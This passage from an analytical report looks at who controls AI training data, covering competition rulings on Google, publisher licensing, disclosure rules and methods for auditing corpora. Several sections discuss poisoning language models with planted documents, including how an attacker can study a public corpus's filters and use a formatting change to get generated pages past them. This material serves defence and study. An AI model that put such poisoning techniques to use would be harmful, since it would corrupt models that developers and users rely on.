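Google's advantage in training is also smaller than it looks, because publishers have long been able to opt out. Google-Extended, a setting in robots.txt, lets a site keep its text out of the training of Google's models outside search without leaving the search results. Publishers lacked a good way to opt out of the AI features inside search, such as AI Overview summaries. Google's joint control of search and AI crawling has therefore probably helped its live answers more than its base models.

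### What the competition rulings change

In June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers withhold their pages from AI features in search. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) covers training, fine-tuning and live answers. For live answers, publishers must be able to opt out page by page. Google has nine months to comply.

The order doesn't require Google to remove text that is already in its models, and it still lets Google use a withheld page that it finds in an open-source dataset. An article that Common Crawl saved could therefore still reach a Google model through an open corpus. The campaign group Foxglove objects that nobody will independently audit Google's compliance, according to Computer Weekly's *Publishers can now opt out of Google AI summaries and training*.

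Cloudflare wanted the CMA to make Google run separate crawlers for search and AI. A publisher could then block the AI crawler on its own server instead of trusting Google to honour a setting. The CMA agreed that this would work but rejected it as more expensive than better controls, partly because small costs at each site would add up across Google's index.

The order may have the side effect of worsening Google's training data. If reputable publishers use the new controls and propagandists don't, Google's text will come to resemble what its rivals can already collect. Competition would be fairer, but no developer would have better data than before. Google could make up the loss by paying publishers. In June it was reportedly seeking wider rights from them, including the right to train on their work, according to MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026).

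The EU has taken a different approach and told Google to share its search data. Under the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), rival search engines, including AI chatbots with search functions, can get the data from January 2027. PPC Land reports the Commission's reasoning that Google has around 90% of the search market and Bing about 5%, so rivals can't collect enough data of their own to catch up. Google appealed in September, according to Schwartz's *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (2026).

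Search data are records of what people searched for, saw and clicked. A rival could use them to rank sources, and perhaps to filter a corpus, but not to access pages that block its crawler. A separate EU investigation is more relevant to that problem. It examines whether Google gives itself privileged access to publishers' content and so puts rival model developers at a disadvantage, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025). French publishers were still adding evidence in October 2026, according to Rijo's *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (2026).

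American judges have found that Google illegally maintained monopolies in search and advertising technology, but they declined to break up the company. Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that these rulings leave Google with the tools it uses against competitors. The government has appealed the search case to seek stronger remedies, and both sides asked the court to hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

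### The gatekeeper argument

*Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (Brookings, 2026) makes the most developed case that a few companies will control good data. The commentary, based on a report by the Open Markets Institute, describes a "double bind" for publishers. AI answers take away their visitors, so they need licensing income, but to get it they increasingly depend on marketplaces and tools from large technology companies. Some of these companies, including Google and Microsoft, also provide the AI answers that take away the visitors.

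The commentary divides the market into three tiers. A few famous publishers make private deals directly. Others sell through intermediaries, many of them start-ups that a large company could buy. Local newspapers, minority-language media and most specialist outlets sell nothing. The proposed remedies include collective bargaining and statutory licensing, in which the law sets the rates and a publisher can opt out to make its own deal.

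Brookings overstates one piece of the supporting evidence when it writes that the extra clicks publishers got from having a deal had "essentially evaporated" by the end of 2025. In Price's figures from the same report, click-through rates fell from 8.8% to 1.3% for publishers with deals and from 0.8% to 0.27% for those without. Publishers with deals still got nearly five times the rate of the others, although neither rate is high enough to sustain a publisher.

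Brookings is mainly concerned with publishers' bargaining power, so applying its argument to trustworthy models is an inference. A small third-tier newspaper near a front line or in a minority language may be the only reputable source on its subject. If it closes, propagandists can fill the gap, and every developer gets worse text, including those that can afford any licence. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it. If it is real, concentration could eventually hurt the gatekeepers' own models.

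Marketplaces could also help small developers. A university can't negotiate with 35 publishers, but it could buy from a single marketplace if it could afford the price. Microsoft's marketplace opened with eight invited publishers, so its initial selection was small.

### What small developers can share

Many protections for a training corpus are inexpensive to copy. The Allen Institute's filters and Common Crawl's captures from before 2022 are free to everyone, so a university can start from the same pages as a frontier laboratory.

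DFRLab argues for auditing shared archives before anyone trains on them. If a thorough audit cost $1 million a year and 30 developers split the cost equally, each would pay about $33,000. A propaganda site found by one auditor would be removed from all 30 developers' training data. But all 30 would also miss whatever the audit missed, so an attacker who got past it once would reach every one of them.

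Collective licences could help with current news, particularly if fees rose with a developer's revenue. But a non-profit presumably couldn't republish the licensed articles in an open corpus, so outsiders could no longer inspect that part of the data.

Small developers may also have a slight advantage because smaller models may be harder to poison. In Hu and colleagues' agent experiments, the largest model learned the planted action far more readily than the smallest. Those models were much smaller than commercial ones, so the result is weak evidence about frontier systems, but it does not suggest that larger models are safer.

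### The transparency dilemma

Olmo 3's training corpus is public, so anyone who suspects a fungicide maker of planting praise in it can search for the brand, read the pages that mention it, and train a small model without those pages. People outside OpenAI can't do this for its commercial models.

Attackers can also read an open corpus and see which sites survived filtering. Graf and colleagues point out that nobody has worked out how much this helps them. Testing drafts against public filters did little to help planted comments pass. But with the formatting change from *Anti-AI in the Wild*, an attacker who wanted 250 whole generated pages to pass would need to generate about 270 pages instead of about 1,520.

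Keeping training data secret has drawbacks too. Outsiders who might have spotted the planted pages can't inspect the data, while attackers can still question each new model to see whether their text had an effect.

Some compromises are reasonable. A developer can publish its corpus after training, when nobody can add to it, and change a few filters before the next model. It can publish everything except one detector. Or it can keep the corpus secret and let independent auditors search it. This may be the only option for licensed text, but it works only if people trust the auditors.

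### What developers have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. In the official template, developers report the main kinds of data they used, including public datasets, licensed text, crawled pages, user data and synthetic data. They must also list the top 10% of crawled domains by amount of content, though small companies can give a shorter list. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, also requires a summary of training data.

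A list of domains can reveal large sources of adversarial content. Hosts in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl average about 53 pages each, so a site with 40,000 pages, like the English-language Pravda site, should make the top 10% if a developer crawled it fully. But the list wouldn't reveal a comment planted on a respected gardening site, because it names domains rather than pages. The template also doesn't require developers to disclose how they search for planted text.

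Frontier laboratories have typically disclosed less about their sources. The reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models have listed broad categories, such as public web pages, data from partners and data from users, without giving the share from each. No frontier laboratory seems to have published detailed results of a search for poison in its own corpus. Anthropic knows about the risk, since its researchers helped run the 250-document experiments, but outsiders can't tell what the company does about it. It may have good reason not to reveal its defences to attackers.

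### What would count as proof?

Suppose a developer reads a random sample of its corpus and finds nothing planted. If a share s of the documents is planted, the chance of missing all of them in a sample of n is (1 − s)^n. Getting that chance down to 5% takes a sample of about

n = 3 / s.

If 250 of the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's mix are planted, s is about eight in 100 million and n is about 38 million.

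People would need 3.2 million hours to read the sample at five minutes a document. At $30 an hour, that would cost about $95 million, which a frontier laboratory could afford but a university couldn't. Assuming a price of $1 per million tokens, a language model could read the same 54 billion tokens for $54,000, or every web page in the mix for about $4.5 million. Almost anyone could therefore afford to have a model read at least a sample.

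Recognising planted text is the hard part, as the tests of detectors showed. A checker that recognises only one planted document in ten needs a sample ten times as large. Money doesn't solve the problem of recognition, which is the main reason to doubt that wealthy developers can demonstrate much more than poor ones.

Nobody can currently show that a model trained on the open web is free of planted behaviour and claims. Developers who publish their training data can come closest on narrow questions, such as whether the corpus includes a known propaganda site. Frontier laboratories can probably test their models more thoroughly, but outsiders mostly have to trust the results they report.

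An auditor could improve on this by slipping 100 harmless planted documents into the raw crawl without telling the engineers. If the filters caught 90 of them, and also caught 900 real ones, then roughly

900 × (1 − 0.9) / 0.9 = 100

real ones got through. A non-profit could run this test as easily as a large company. The estimate would hold only for attacks that resemble the auditor's documents, so the auditor would have to keep inventing new ones.
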